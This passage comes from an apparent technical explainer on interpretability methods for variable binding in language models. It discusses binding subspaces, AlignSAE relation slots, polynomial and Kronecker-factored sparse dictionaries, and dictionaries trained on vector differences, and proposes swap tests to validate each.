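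In small trained attention heads, the method found the right number of dimensions for each of two properties when the head had room for both. Swapping two tokens' key components in these subspaces moved all the attention from one token to the other. Lee and colleagues also report low-dimensional subspaces for binding in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. But someone has to choose the property first, and they caution that it may not be the unit the model uses. To test a binding subspace, researchers could swap the values for Alice and Bob and check whether the model swaps their countries. They could repeat the test with names and subjects that were not used to find the subspace.

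### Slots for named relations

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reserve one latent for each relation on a list. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people and asked it about six relations, such as a person's birth city or university. They first trained a dictionary in the ordinary way, with 10,000 free latents and six reserved ones. They then used labelled questions to train each reserved latent to respond to its own relation, and added penalties that kept the reserved latents distinct from the free ones and made the reserved latents useful for predicting the answer.

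Swapping one relation's slot for another's produced the intended change in 94.8% of cases. In a harder task with 20 relations, where a question might ask for the classmate of someone's mentor, swaps succeeded four times as often as with an ordinary dictionary. But the ordinary dictionary had no labels, so a difference of means computed from the same questions would be a fairer comparison.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one slots come from the supervision and may not reflect how the model organises its representations. The slots also identify only which relation a question is about, not which items the relation connects. For example, the birth-city slot should respond the same way to questions about Alice and Bob. To show binding, a method would also have to identify the person and the city, and distinguish the right pairing from the wrong one.

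### Products and differences

A polynomial dictionary adds products of latents to the reconstruction:

x̂ = b + the sum of zᵢdᵢ + the sum of zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ

The extra directions dᵢⱼ can represent a meaning that appears only when two latents are active together, as in the *PolySAE* example "kick the bucket". This needs no labels, but the product of the "dog" and "man" latents is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". To distinguish the two sentences, the latents would have to include roles, such as "dog as subject", and an ordinary sum of those latents can already distinguish them.

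Lamsiyah and colleagues include Kronecker factorisation among ways to organise a dictionary. It is based on the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of another. A list of 77 nouns and a list of two roles would give 154 combinations, including "actor as subject" and "actor as object". This would supply the link between echo features that an ordinary dictionary leaves out. But reconstruction alone doesn't require the lists to separate nouns from roles. A good test would be to leave "professor as subject" out of training and check whether the dictionary can predict its direction, then use that direction to edit the model.

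Wattenberg and Viégas suggested training dictionaries on the differences between token vectors, as a research direction rather than a tested method. Subtracting one vector from another cancels the content the two tokens share, and what remains might include their relation. The training needs no labels, but someone has to choose which pairs of tokens to include, because a 500-token text has 249,500 ordered pairs.

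Subtracting one token's vector from the other's would also cancel matching identifiers. Suppose Alice's vector contains s times a direction and France's contains t times the same direction, where s and t are again 1 or −1. The difference s − t is 0 if the two belong together and 2 or −2 if they don't. Two latents could then detect the two kinds of mismatch, and a match would show up only as neither latent activating. If the identifiers use different directions for people and countries, the difference vector keeps s and t separate, and the dictionary still has to learn which combinations match. Either way, researchers would need to change one token's identifier and check that the model's answer changes along with the latents.
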